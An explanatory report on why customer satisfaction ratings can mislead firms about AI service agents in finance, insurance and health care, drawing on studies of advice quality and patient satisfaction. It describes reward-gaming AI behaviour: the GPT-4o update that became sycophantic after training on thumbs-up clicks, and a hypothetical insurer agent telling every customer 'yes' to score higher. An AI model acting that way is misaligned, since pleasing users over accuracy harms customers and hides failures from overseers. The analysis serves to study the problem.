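# When satisfied customers and good outcomes diverge for AI service agents

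## How are AI service agents scored, and why might a good score mislead?

An AI service agent is an AI system that deals with customers on a firm's behalf by answering questions, giving advice, making sales or acting on their accounts. Firms judge these agents largely by satisfaction ratings, in which customers score an interaction themselves with stars, a survey answer from 1 to 5 or a thumbs-up. Ratings are a fair guide for many services because customers can check the result. For example, someone who asked for a new delivery address can check whether the address changed.

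Much of finance, health care and insurance is harder to check. The outcome of a service is what happens to the customer as a result, such as money kept or lost, an illness treated or a claim paid. It may arrive years after the conversation, and even then the customer may not recognise it. If ratings and outcomes diverge, a firm that picks its agents by rating can end up with one that customers like but that serves them badly.

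### What the agents do

Until recently, digital customer support relied on scripts and narrow chatbots. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describes newer systems that can handle varied customer language. It also describes firms moving from software that recommends actions to software that takes them. Mills expects firms to automate routine, reversible work first and keep people on disputed transactions, complicated complaints and possible fraud.

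AI adoption is broad, but some of it is at an early stage. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 74% of surveyed financial firms had AI customer support at pilot stage or beyond. It also found that 52% were adopting agentic AI, meaning systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, though most of those firms were still piloting it. European insurers have adopted AI faster for paperwork than for dealing with customers. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, found that nearly two-thirds of the 347 insurers that responded already used generative AI. Only 36% of the reported uses were customer-facing, and most of those were proofs of concept.

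Service agents do widely varied jobs. *Travelers to enhance customer experience with new Agentic AI Claim Assistant* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026) reported that the US insurer had launched a voice agent for customers who phone to file a car damage claim. Allianz has a voice assistant for roadside help, and its Australian arm automates claims for food that spoils in a power cut. At Sutter Health, a Californian hospital and clinic network, agents handle appointments, prescriptions and billing questions. In March 2026, the health insurer UnitedHealthcare introduced Avery, an agent for about 6.5 million members of employer health plans. It explains coverage, estimates costs, reports whether a claim has gone through and can phone a doctor's office to book a visit.

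### The measures

Four measures are commonly used to score AI service agents. In a customer satisfaction survey, often called CSAT, customers answer a question such as "Were you satisfied with the help you received?" on a short scale. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are a cruder version, attached to a single reply.

The net promoter score (NPS) starts from a different question: how likely is the customer to recommend the service? The usual scale runs from 0 to 10. Firms count answers of 9 or 10 as promoters, 7 or 8 as passives and anything lower as detractors, and then compute

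NPS = percentage of promoters − percentage of detractors.

With 60 promoters, 25 passives and 15 detractors among 100 customers, the net promoter score is 45. Because the calculation only counts how many customers fall in each group, a customer who moves from 1 to 6 doesn't change the score, while one who moves from 8 to 9 raises it by one point. A transactional net promoter score (tNPS) comes from asking the same question immediately after a support contact.

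The self-service rate is the share of customer requests closed without a human employee. Firms like it because it tracks staffing costs, but it doesn't include any feedback from customers. If a firm counts only handovers to staff, a customer who gave up and closed the chat is counted the same as one who got an answer.

Companies tend to base public claims about their agents on one of these measures. UnitedHealthcare announced that members using Avery needed no human advocate 90% of the time, which is close to a self-service rate. Cigna Healthcare (2025), another US health insurer, announced that more than four in five customers found its virtual assistant helpful. Neither figure measures whether the agents' answers about coverage were correct.

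### Where ratings act on an agent

A firm can use ratings just to monitor an AI service agent, or it can use them to change how the agent behaves. The more directly a firm optimises a score, the more any flaw in that score will shape the agent. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how engineers at Nubank, a Latin American digital bank with more than 100 million users, build and test customer support agents.

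Monitoring puts the least weight on these scores. Nubank releases a new version to between 1% and 5% of traffic and watches its tNPS, self-service rate, error rate and how often it transfers customers to staff. A bad result is a reason to investigate before releasing the version more widely.

Ratings also help a firm choose between versions. The standard method is an A/B test, in which software randomly assigns customers to different versions and the firm compares the scores. Nubank tested ten variants of its card-delivery agent this way, although automated checks removed unpromising candidates before they reached many customers.

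Engineers can also use ratings to tune an agent's prompt, the written instructions that steer it. At Nubank, a persistent tNPS gap in one group of customers can lead them to add a procedure or redesign a tool. Their everyday edits instead respond to faults found by evaluators, which are language models that use a checklist to check conversations for particular faults, such as a failure to verify an address. Three operations analysts labelled example conversations by hand, and an optimisation program called GEPA then rewrote the evaluators' prompts until their verdicts agreed better with the analysts'. GEPA did not change the agent's own prompt, which people edited.

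Scores have the greatest effect when they are used in training, because training changes the model itself. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people rate highly. People first score or compare a sample of replies. Training needs far more scores than people could supply by hand, so engineers use those judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would score a new reply. The language model then writes replies to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward model is limited by what the raters were able to judge. If they could not tell a sound answer about a pension from a merely plausible one, for example, the reward model cannot learn the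 difference from their scores.

Nubank had not gone this far. Gupta and colleagues list fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, as future work.

### Five agents at Nubank

The bank reports results for five deployed agents. The card-delivery agent answers "where is my card?", and the others handle overdue personal loans, credit limits, card management and product explanations. The table shows changes in percentage points, with the largest tNPS gain first, and the difference in tNPS between each agent and the bank's expert human staff.

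| Agent | Change in tNPS | Change in self-service rate | tNPS compared with expert staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Product explainer | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limit | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |

The card-delivery gains look large partly because the starting point was low. The baseline agent could only search help articles or transfer the customer to a person. Later versions could look up the courier's tracking data and order a replacement card. Customers rated the agent higher once it could do what they were asking for, which is how a rating should work. Across the versions, tNPS also tended to rise as the evaluators found fewer faults, so two fairly independent measures agreed.

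Gupta and colleagues write that the self-service rate and tNPS usually trade off, because a firm can raise tNPS by sending hard cases and frustrated customers to staff and leaving the easy ones to the AI. Nubank scores its AI and its human experts separately, so a customer who moves to a human no longer lowers the AI's score. One change to the card-delivery agent was a feature that detects frustration and offers a transfer early, which on its own could have raised the agent's tNPS without improving its service. But the agent's self-service rate rose by 29 points over the same series of versions, so the improvement in tNPS is hard to attribute to handing off difficult customers.

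The debt agent's results are harder to interpret. It simulates repayment offers over different numbers of instalments and guides the customer through them. Its tNPS rose by 40 points, more than any other agent's, and the bank also reports small improvements in the self-service rate and the return rate, and fewer evaluator failures. These measures cover the conversation and its immediate aftermath, not whether the customer could keep up the repayments in the following months. The credit-limit agent recommends other kinds of credit when it cannot offer an increase, and a customer might welcome the suggestion on the day but regret the loan later. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, and the agents work within the bank's existing regulated processes, with human oversight and ways for customers to contest a decision. But tNPS results would look much the same whether or not customers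 later regretted their choices.

### Why firms use ratings anyway

Firms have strong practical reasons to use ratings, since a survey costs almost nothing to send and the answer comes back the same day, early enough to stop a bad release. By contrast, a bank that wants to know whether a customer kept to a repayment plan has to wait, link the conversation to later account records and work out what the customer would have done otherwise. Garvey and colleagues found that 55% of financial firms, and 76% of the large financial institutions, had difficulty measuring even AI's value to themselves.

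Ratings also express something that customers value. People care about courtesy, speed and not having to repeat themselves. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, studied support conversations at a global consumer-goods firm and found customers who gave 5 out of 5 although their problem remained unsolved. One had received an order with its largest item missing. The assistant could not fix this in the chat but took down the details, and the customer gave it full marks. It would be odd to call that rating wrong. The customer was apparently scoring how the assistant handled the complaint, and that is part of the service too. (How often customers miss an outright failure is a separate question, which needs tests with a known right answer.)

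### What a customer cannot rate

A customer satisfaction score can mislead a firm that treats it as evidence about the outcome. Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality well even after receiving it. Car repair is a standard example, because the owner can tell that the engine runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Financial advice, medical treatment and insurance share this problem to some degree. A customer can accurately report that an explanation was clear and friendly but still not know whether the fund it recommended was a sensible choice.

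In other cases the customer would recognise a bad result, but it has not happened yet. Hippocratic AI, a US company, runs an agent that talks by phone with patients who have long-term conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management* (Sanz Ausin, 2026), a study from the company, reports that the agent ends the call by asking "how would you rate this call?" on a scale from 1 to 10, and that the mean score was 8.79. Patients could rate the call, but they could not yet know whether their condition would be better controlled in a year. Having the agent collect its own rating may also discourage harsh answers, especially among patients whose average age was 72.

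Customers never learn some relevant facts. A person who opens a savings account on an agent's suggestion may never find out that the same bank had another with a higher rate and identical terms. Asking again later does not help, because in five years the customer could be just as content while still missing out on the extra interest.

An invented example puts numbers on the problem. A travel insurer's agent gets the same question from 1,000 customers: does my policy cover my illness? For 800 of them the true answer is yes, and for 200 it is no. A candid agent tells each customer the truth. The 800 give it 4.5 out of 5 on average and the other 200, who have just had bad news, give it 3.0. Its mean rating is

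(800 × 4.5 + 200 × 3.0) / 1,000 = 4.2.

Now take an agent that tells everyone yes. Everyone is pleased, and its mean rating is 4.5.

Suppose that 5% of the 200 later fall ill abroad and claim £4,000 each, and that the insurer refuses to pay. Those ten people lose £40,000 in total. With a candid answer, they could have bought a different policy or stayed at home. The survey closed long before any of this happened, so the agent that misled them still scores 0.3 points higher on the insurer's dashboard. Its self-service rate is probably better too, because customers who are told yes have little reason to ask for a human.

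Sending another survey after the trips would help only a little. The ten make up 1% of the customers who asked, so a random sample of 100 would include one of them on average, and about 35% of such samples would include none. Even if the survey reached all ten and each changed a 4.5 to a 1, the misleading agent's mean would drop only to 4.465, still well above 4.2. A customer who loses £4,000 can take at most a few points off one rating among a thousand, so a mean rating is poor at detecting harm that is rare and large.

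### Who answers

The calculation so far assumes that everyone in the sample replies. In the consumer-goods firm's data, customers rated only 537 of 8,880 support contacts, about 6%. Hong and Potteiger used a language model, GPT-4.1, to estimate customer satisfaction from the transcript of every contact, on a scale of 1 to 5. The estimates averaged 3.62 for customers who had left a rating and 2.91 for those who had not. This suggests that customers who answer surveys are happier than those who don't, and that the firm's ratings made its service look better than it was.

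How much better is uncertain, because the researchers could check the model's estimates only for the minority of customers who had given a rating, where the correlation was about 0.65. The researchers also work for Dimension Labs, whose software analyzed the conversations. The estimates would be no use to the travel insurer, because they cover only satisfaction, and the 200 customers who were wrongly told yes sound cheerful in their transcripts. If 6% of the insurer's 1,000 customers answered a later survey, and the replies came at random, there would be about a 54% chance that none of the ten was among those who replied.

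Hippocratic AI's figures have a similar gap. Patients stayed to the end in 49% of the 4,415 calls that Sanz Ausin analysed, and only those calls could produce a score. The scores therefore exclude anyone who hung up early, whether out of irritation or because they had to answer the door.

### When the rating becomes the target

The problems above would exist even if nobody acted on satisfaction ratings. Acting on them adds another problem, described by Goodhart's law, which is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A satisfaction rating is a proxy, a measure used in place of the thing one cares about. Goodhart's law holds that a proxy loses its value once people optimise for it, because they can usually raise the measure without improving what it stands for.

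A little algebra shows when this should worry a firm. Write an agent's average rating as S = Q + A, where Q reflects real benefit to customers and A reflects appeal alone: warmth, confidence, welcome news. Suppose that Q and A vary independently across the versions a firm might release, each following a normal distribution. If a firm picks a version whose rating is s points above average, the expected gain in real benefit is

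s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(A)),

where Var stands for the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity spreads. When customers can judge the service, Q accounts for most of the spread in ratings and nearly all of the gain is real. This is roughly the situation with a lost bank card. For a credence good, most of the differences in ratings may come from A, and then most of what the firm has selected is charm.

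The travel insurer is in a worse position, because its Q and A are not independent and candour lowers the rating. If Q and A are negatively correlated strongly enough (covariance below −Var(Q)), the version with the higher rating serves customers less well on average, and the firm would do better to pick a version at random.

A good score is also more likely to mislead the more an agent is optimised for it. Ten variants written by engineers differ only in ways the engineers thought of, and few people would deliberately write an agent that says yes to everyone. Training tries a far wider range of replies and reinforces those that score well, including some that nobody intended.

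The nearest real case involves a general assistant rather than a bank's or an insurer's agent. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or pleased them at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI noted that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in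 check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Because several changes were made at once, measuring how much the clicks contributed would require controlled training experiments.

The episode clearly shows how the same kind of evidence can fail twice, first in training and then in testing. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, its other evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns. But a model trained partly on thumbs-up clicks will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, so the trial offered little independent reassurance about a fault that the training had helped to produce.

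## Can customers tell good financial advice from bad?

Researchers can test whether customers recognize good financial advice by having experts grade the advice those customers rated. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), a financial regulator, did this with human advisers in 2011. Its *Shadow shopping study of retirement advice* (2012) found that customers and experts disagreed sharply about the same advice.

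### ASIC's shadow shoppers

In a shadow shopping study, real customers buy a service and let researchers examine what they got. ASIC's 64 shoppers were aged 50 to 69 and already wanted advice about retirement. They chose their own advisers, who worked for 36 licensed firms. They also paid for the advice themselves, according to the Australian Senate Standing Committee on Economics' *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2012). At least two ASIC analysts graded each piece of advice as good, adequate or poor, using benchmarks ASIC had developed with a 12-person panel from the industry, the financial ombudsman and a consumer body.

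The analysts graded two of the 64 examples of advice good (3%), 58% adequate and 39% poor. The customers rated the advice much more highly. *Disclosure* (2019), a joint report by ASIC and the Dutch financial markets regulator, AFM, says 86% of them considered their advice good and 81% trusted it "a lot". Only 5% called it poor, according to InvestSMART, an Australian investment website.

If all 64 customers answered, about 55 thought their advice was good, but only 39 had received advice that was adequate or better. So at least 16 people approved of advice that the analysts graded poor. ASIC gave that grade to advice that lacked the reasonable basis required by law.

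Many of the faults were omissions, which are hard to spot unless you know what should be there. Some advisers left a client's debts out of the plan. Others recommended a new product without explaining which features of the old one the client would lose. In about 44% of the written advice, advisers did not consider how long the client's money would last, which is much of what people approaching retirement need to know. Sales interests also influenced the advice. Money Management, an Australian trade publication, reported that advisers from the four biggest banks recommended an in-house product in 11 of 13 consultations. ASIC accepted that some of these products may have been as good as what the client already had, but others cost more.

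ASIC was not surprised that customers missed all this, since people who understand personal finance well are less likely to hire an adviser. Australian advisers must give clients a document that explains the basis for the advice and any payments the adviser will receive. ASIC and AFM argue that such a document cannot supply the expertise needed to judge the advice, so people rely on rapport, a familiar brand, or a shared language or religion. One investor in an earlier ASIC study bought a risky, unrated company debt product after a long chat in Polish with a salesperson, who struck her as very honest. In a later ASIC survey, reported by ifa, another trade publication, many participants did not feel equipped to judge an adviser's expertise. They looked for other things instead, including an ability to explain things in a way they understood.

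The sample of 64 people was small, and ASIC did not present it as representative. The customers may also have meant something different by "good", such as polite, clear and prompt. The analysts' grades are better informed than the customers', but they are still a proxy for outcomes, because the analysts assessed the advice on paper and did not track how anyone fared in retirement.

But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In a larger 2006 survey of 306 examples of advice on retirement savings, ASIC found that consumers were "rarely able to detect bad advice". It calculated that participants whose advisers told them to switch funds would lose an average of 16% of their retirement benefits, or A$37,043. In the Netherlands, consultants compared mortgage advisers' online ratings with the grades given by a bank that worked with them, and found no relation between the two. The bank's grades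 may partly reflect what suited the bank, but the comparison is close to the situation of a firm that relies on star ratings.

Firms and journalists have nonetheless treated ratings as evidence of quality. After a critical shadow shopping report in 2003, an industry survey asked 576 clients of seven Australian advice businesses about their planners, and 88% answered "good" or "very good". *ACA shadow shoppers got it wrong* (Evans, 2004) presented this as contradicting the critics, but ASIC's later results show that both findings could easily be true. Expert grading takes far more work than a survey. The 2011 study occupied four full-time ASIC staff for ten months.

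### When the client arrives with a bad idea

Customers often bring advisers their own plans, some of which are mistaken. To study how human advisers respond, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to meet them. Each auditor presented one of several investment portfolios.

The portfolios differed in whether correcting them would help or hurt the adviser's income. Some auditors had returns-chasing portfolios, which meant buying whatever had gone up recently. That is a poor strategy, but it suits an adviser who earns money from trades and new funds. Other auditors held either a lot of stock in a single company or index funds, which track a whole market for very low fees. Those holdings gave the adviser a financial reason to recommend something else.

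The advisers failed to correct their clients' biases and often reinforced the ones that were profitable. They encouraged clients who chased returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even on clients who already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio of index funds. A simple desire to please doesn't explain this, because advisers who only wanted to please would have endorsed the index funds too.

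A client could follow such advice for decades without seeing what it cost. For example, £100,000 that grows by 5% a year before fees is worth about £255,000 after 20 years if fees take 0.2 percentage points off each year's growth, and about £211,000 if they take 1.2 points. The client paying higher fees is about £45,000 worse off but has still seen the money more than double, and may well be grateful to the adviser.

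### The cheerful adviser and the careful one

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison of ratings and expert judgement to AI financial advisors. The study recruited 64 people from a university who were interested in investing and obtained usable data from 60.

Each participant played an investor from a short story written for the study. One investor liked fast-growing healthcare companies, another wanted steady dividends from established firms, and the third was a risk-taker looking for undervalued shares. Each story implied three preferences, and an AI adviser interviewed the participant to find out what they were. The participant then discussed four stocks with the adviser, one at a time, and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had already scored each stock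 from 0 to 3, giving one point for each preference it satisfied. Finally, the participant rated the adviser from 1 to 7 on seven questions.

The researchers measured the quality of the advice by how closely the participant's ranking matched the expert's. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for four stocks without ties is

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 10.

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and random guessing averages 0. Swapping two neighbouring stocks lowers a perfect score to 0.8.

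Each participant tried two advisers, in random order. About half compared a baseline adviser, which had no information about the investor's preferences, with a personalised one that had the results of the interview. The rest compared two personalised advisers with different personalities. The prompt for one made it extroverted, agreeable and open, but low in conscientiousness. The other was conscientious, but also more anxious and less agreeable. All four ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta.

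| Adviser | Match with expert ranking | "Understands my needs" | Overall satisfaction | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.11 | 5.76 | 5.35 | 5.31 |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 5.72 | 5.69 | 5.48 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 5.50 | 5.58 | 5.46 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 5.50 | 5.27 | 4.89 |

People were more willing to use the extroverted adviser than the conscientious one (p = 0.005), although their rankings matched the expert's less well after talking to it. The paper's abstract also mentions increased satisfaction with the extroverted adviser, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Emotional trust differed significantly only among participants whose preferences both advisers had captured reasonably well (p = 0.034). With seven questions, a few low p-values can occur by chance. A standard correction would require p to be below about 0.007, and only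 the result for intention to use meets that threshold.

The transcripts suggest why people preferred the extroverted adviser. It used more positive words, while the conscientious adviser used more negative and uncertain ones. The researchers also found that the extroverted adviser focused on a stock's attractions and overlooked serious drawbacks. Some participants described it as clear, assertive and cheerful, and found the conscientious one analytical but less confident. An adviser who mentions an investment's risks will tend to sound less sure of it, so customers who favour confidence may be penalising advisers for being candid.

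Participants gave the baseline adviser 5.76 for understanding their needs and the personalised adviser 5.72, even though the baseline had no access to the investor's preferences. Only one of the seven ratings, for providing the necessary financial knowledge, was significantly higher for the personalised adviser.

### How far to trust these results

The study may not have established which adviser was worse, so the finding that people preferred the worse one needs some caution. Takayanagi and colleagues report no significance test for the gap between the average scores of 0.12 and 0.26, and a rough calculation suggests that it could easily be chance. Scores for random rankings of four stocks have a standard deviation of about 0.58. With some 30 rankings per adviser, the difference between two averages therefore has a standard error of about 0.15, slightly larger than the observed gap of 0.14.

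The other comparison gives better evidence of a difference in quality. The correlation for the personalised adviser rose to 0.48 when the interview had captured more than half of the investor's preferences, significantly above the baseline's 0.11, but fell to −0.23 when it hadn't. The researchers conclude that a misinformed adviser steers people towards the wrong stocks. That is plausible, but some interviews failed because participants confused terms such as "growth stock" and "value stock", and those people might have ranked the stocks badly with any adviser.

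Even when the interviews succeeded, participants rated the two advisers similarly, giving the personalised adviser 5.81 for satisfaction and the baseline 5.43 (p = 0.098). The better adviser did score higher, and a larger study might find that customers notice some of the difference in quality. But in the existing data, ratings were a weak guide to quality, and an adviser's manner could influence them at least as much as quality did.

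Role-play adds further uncertainty. Someone acting out another person's preferences has no money at stake and may be slower to notice an adviser's misunderstanding than a real investor, who knows their own circumstances better. But the participants were all interested in finance, so they may have been better judges than the average bank customer. The expert assessed only whether a stock fitted three stated preferences, not whether it made money.

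The experiment, run in late 2024, also used Llama-3.1 8B, a small model even then. Its interviews captured only 53% of the risk-taking investor's preferences on average, compared with 89% for a human expert. A bank deploying an agent today would use a much more capable model.

### What newer models recommend

About half of adults in the US and the UK report using AI models for financial guidance, according to surveys cited in *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2025, revised July 2026). The paper's own findings on the quality of that guidance are encouraging. The researchers asked 1,000 US adults to write the prompts they would use to get advice on spending and investing. The researchers then simulated whole lifetimes in which people followed the answers from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, through realistic changes in wages, employment and markets.

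Many people would manage their money better if they followed the advice. Virtually everyone in the simulation saved more than $10,000 by age 30, whereas many of the survey's respondents, of all ages, had saved little. Almost everyone in the simulation invested in the stock market, mostly through diversified funds instead of single stocks or crypto, and held a smaller share in stocks as they aged past 45. This is roughly what standard economic theory recommends. The advice also compares well with that of the human advisers who encouraged clients to chase returns, although a general assistant has no funds of its own to sell, while a bank's agent may have some.

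Customers would struggle to see the faults in the advice. It relied on round numbers and simple rules. It included sharp spending cuts for people who had lost their jobs, even those with enough savings to avoid the cuts, and spending levels that were too low for retirees' wealth. A customer could mistake either recommendation for prudence.

Some of the differences appeared only when comparing customers, so no customer could detect them from their own conversation. Average wealth at 60 in the simulation was around 5% higher with prompts written by men, by people with high financial literacy or by people who had asked AI for financial guidance before. The model recommended putting a larger share into stocks for men than for women. About a third of that gap came from the gender label alone, as the model answered the same prompt differently when the researchers added that the writer was a man.

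Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, found another problem that is invisible in a single conversation. They gave four OpenAI models the details of 1,000 invented clients and asked them to build each client a portfolio from 20 products. The clients' ages, incomes, savings and other characteristics varied almost independently, so Ross and Lo could use simpler statistical models to identify which details had driven the recommendations.

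In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. The models recommended stocks to clients who called themselves aggressive and bonds to those who called themselves conservative. Income hardly mattered. Ross and Lo measure this concentration by squaring each client detail's share of the weight and adding up the squares. The score is 1 when a single detail carries all the weight, and it was 0.78 for GPT-4o's stock allocations.

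Advisers can reasonably consider risk tolerance, but a client who enjoys risk should not have most of their money in stocks if they need it for a house next year. Suitability rules in the US and elsewhere therefore call for advisers to weigh a client's circumstances together. An agent that relies on stated risk tolerance may still seem attentive to the client, because the portfolio it recommends matches how they described themselves.

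The newer GPT-5.4 models relied less on risk tolerance than GPT-4o did, but they gave different clients more similar portfolios. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between two clients' portfolios was 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.36 for GPT-5.4, so the newer models were not better on every measure. More similar portfolios are not necessarily worse, since a good low-cost fund suits many people, and Ross and Lo do not claim to know the correct portfolio for each client.

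Their test of web search gives more reason to doubt that customers can judge advice by its explanation. When GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the models, had to search the web first, its portfolios became better diversified but less personal, with the similarity between them rising from 0.33 to 0.42. Yet two other AI models compared the written explanations and rated the ones produced with web search as better tailored to the client in 87% of cases. The judges were not customers, but a customer reading one explanation would have even less information, with no other explanation to compare it to.

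### Would better models solve the problem?

Better models probably make bad advice rarer. The lifetime simulations suggest that a current general model gives many people better advice than they follow now. Choukhmane and colleagues got similar results from Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. If every agent a firm might deploy gives good advice, choosing the most popular one does little harm.

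But better advice does not make customers better at judging it. Neither Choukhmane and colleagues nor Ross and Lo asked customers to rate the advice, so their studies cannot show whether customers would notice the remaining mistakes. These may well be harder to spot than a small model's mistakes because they come with fluent, detailed explanations.

Suppose a bank replaces an agent that gives poor advice to 39 customers in 100 with one that gives poor advice to only 1 in 100. If customers rate poor advice as highly as good advice, the average rating stays the same. The bank could not tell from its ratings that the new agent was better, or that a later update had undone the improvement.

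AI could also help customers judge advice. Anyone can now paste a recommendation into a second model and ask what is wrong with it, which is far cheaper than hiring another adviser. The second model might catch a high fee or a forgotten debt. This would help less if both models missed the same problems, and it only helps customers who think to check advice that already seems good.

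## Do more satisfied patients get better care?

Researchers can test ratings more thoroughly in health care than in finance, because they can link patient surveys to medical records, insurance claims and death certificates. In 2018, patient experience made up a quarter of the score that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, used to adjust hospital payments (Trinh, Fortier and Kain, 2019, *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*).

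Two findings on this question seem to conflict but can both be true, depending on what the surveys asked and whom the researchers compared. In one large US cohort, the most satisfied patients had the highest death rate over the next few years. In a review of 55 studies, patients who reported better experiences tended to get safer and more effective care.

### The most satisfied patients died at a higher rate

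*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 US adults who had seen a doctor in the past year. Patients reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their care overall from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged the five answers, split patients into four groups by score and compared what happened to each group afterwards.

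| Outcome | Most satisfied group compared with least satisfied | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency department visit | 8% lower | 16% lower to no difference |
| Odds of a hospital admission | 12% higher | 2% to 23% higher |
| Total health spending | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% higher |
| Death rate | 26% higher | 5% to 53% higher |

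The first four rows cover the year after the survey. The last row covers a subgroup of 36,428 people over an average of 3.9 years, during which 1,396 died. Its hazard ratio of 1.26 means that, at any given time, the most satisfied patients were dying at a 26% higher rate than the least satisfied, after adjustment for age, income, insurance, smoking, health and earlier use of care. If 35 in every 1,000 of the least satisfied patients died during the study, about 44 in every 1,000 of the most satisfied would have.

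Fenton and colleagues suggest that unnecessary care might explain the deaths. Patients often ask for tests and drugs that will do them little good, doctors often agree, and every treatment carries some risk. Fenton and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors were more likely to order advanced scans for acute back pain if their pay depended more on patient satisfaction. They also worry that doctors who need high scores will avoid subjects that might upset patients, such as drug use.

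This explanation has weaknesses. A spending difference of about 9% seems too small to explain a 26% difference in the death rate, unless the extra care was unusually dangerous. The death rate also didn't rise steadily with satisfaction. It was 8% higher in the second group and 2% higher in the third, and neither difference was statistically significant.

The main objection is that illness could cause both the high satisfaction and the deaths. Seriously ill patients see their doctors more often and get more attention, so they may rate their doctors more highly. Fenton and colleagues anticipated this objection, and found that the most satisfied patients reported better physical and mental health than the least satisfied. If illness explained the result, the hazard ratio should have fallen when the researchers excluded people in poor health and people with three or more chronic diseases, but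 it rose to 1.44.

That reply is good but doesn't settle the matter. After adjustment, people who called their health "poor" had 33% higher odds of being in the most satisfied group than people who called it "excellent", as we would expect if the objection were right. The researchers' list of eight chronic diseases also left out cancer, so a cancer patient with an attentive specialist could have stayed in the analysis as someone with no chronic disease, although the adjustments for earlier spending and visits would have captured some of the difference.

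### Five stars for a prescription

Coughs and colds allow a more direct test of whether patients reward unnecessary treatment. Viruses cause most of these infections, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Martinez and colleagues (2018) studied 8,437 visits for respiratory infections on a US telemedicine platform, where patients rated the 85 doctors they saw. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, 91% of patients who received an antibiotic gave the top rating, compared with 72% of those who received no prescription.

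Martinez calls this "very problematic" in *Are physicians overprescribing antibiotics to get higher ratings from patients?* (Becker's Hospital Review), because it gives doctors a reason to provide unnecessary treatment. *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (CIDRAP, 2019) describes a similar study of more than 12,000 telemedicine visits for children. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in over half of the visits, and those who did were much more likely to get five stars.

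A later study suggests that doctors can refuse antibiotics without lowering their ratings much. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) analysed 47,695 rated visits at Included Health, a US firm that employed several of the researchers. The firm trains its clinicians in when to prescribe antibiotics and how to explain a refusal. The study covered only colds, similar infections and bronchitis, for which the researchers say antibiotics are never appropriate. The table compares the two studies. For the first study, the share of visits comes from NEJM Journal Watch, a research digest for doctors.

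| Patient received | Martinez and colleagues: share of visits | Top ratings | Kambam and colleagues: share of visits | Top ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 66% | 91% | 14.8% | 97.7% |
| Another drug | 15% | 86% | 62.2% | 95.6% |
| No prescription | 18% | 72% | 23.0% | 92.4% |

In the first study, most of the gap in satisfaction was between patients who were prescribed a drug and those who weren't. Patients who got a different drug, such as a cough medicine or nasal spray, were nearly as satisfied as those who got an antibiotic. Clinicians at Included Health prescribed such drugs in most visits, which may have helped keep their ratings high. Patients also rated longer visits slightly higher.

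The satisfaction gap between patients who got an antibiotic and those who got no prescription was 19 percentage points in the first study and about 5 in the second. Training may have narrowed it, but the two services also treated different patients in different years, and the second study excluded conditions for which an antibiotic is sometimes right. Kambam and colleagues question whether a 5-point gap is large enough to matter.

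The difference in ratings between patients who get a prescription and those who don't could matter to a firm that ranks its staff or AI agents by rating. When 95% of visits earn five stars, a provider's rank depends on the few that don't. At Included Health, 2.4% of patients without a prescription gave one star, about 17 times the share among those who got an antibiotic. An A/B test with 1,000 customers per version would easily detect a 5-point gap, and a firm that always kept the higher-scoring version would end up with the one that prescribes more.

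But not every patient wants an antibiotic. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of people with acute coughs in several countries, found that 95% were satisfied with the consultation. Going without an antibiotic lowered satisfaction only among patients who had hoped for one. The clinicians' guesses about which patients were satisfied matched the patients' own answers barely more often than chance. Some doctors may therefore be prescribing to please patients who would have been just as happy without the drug.

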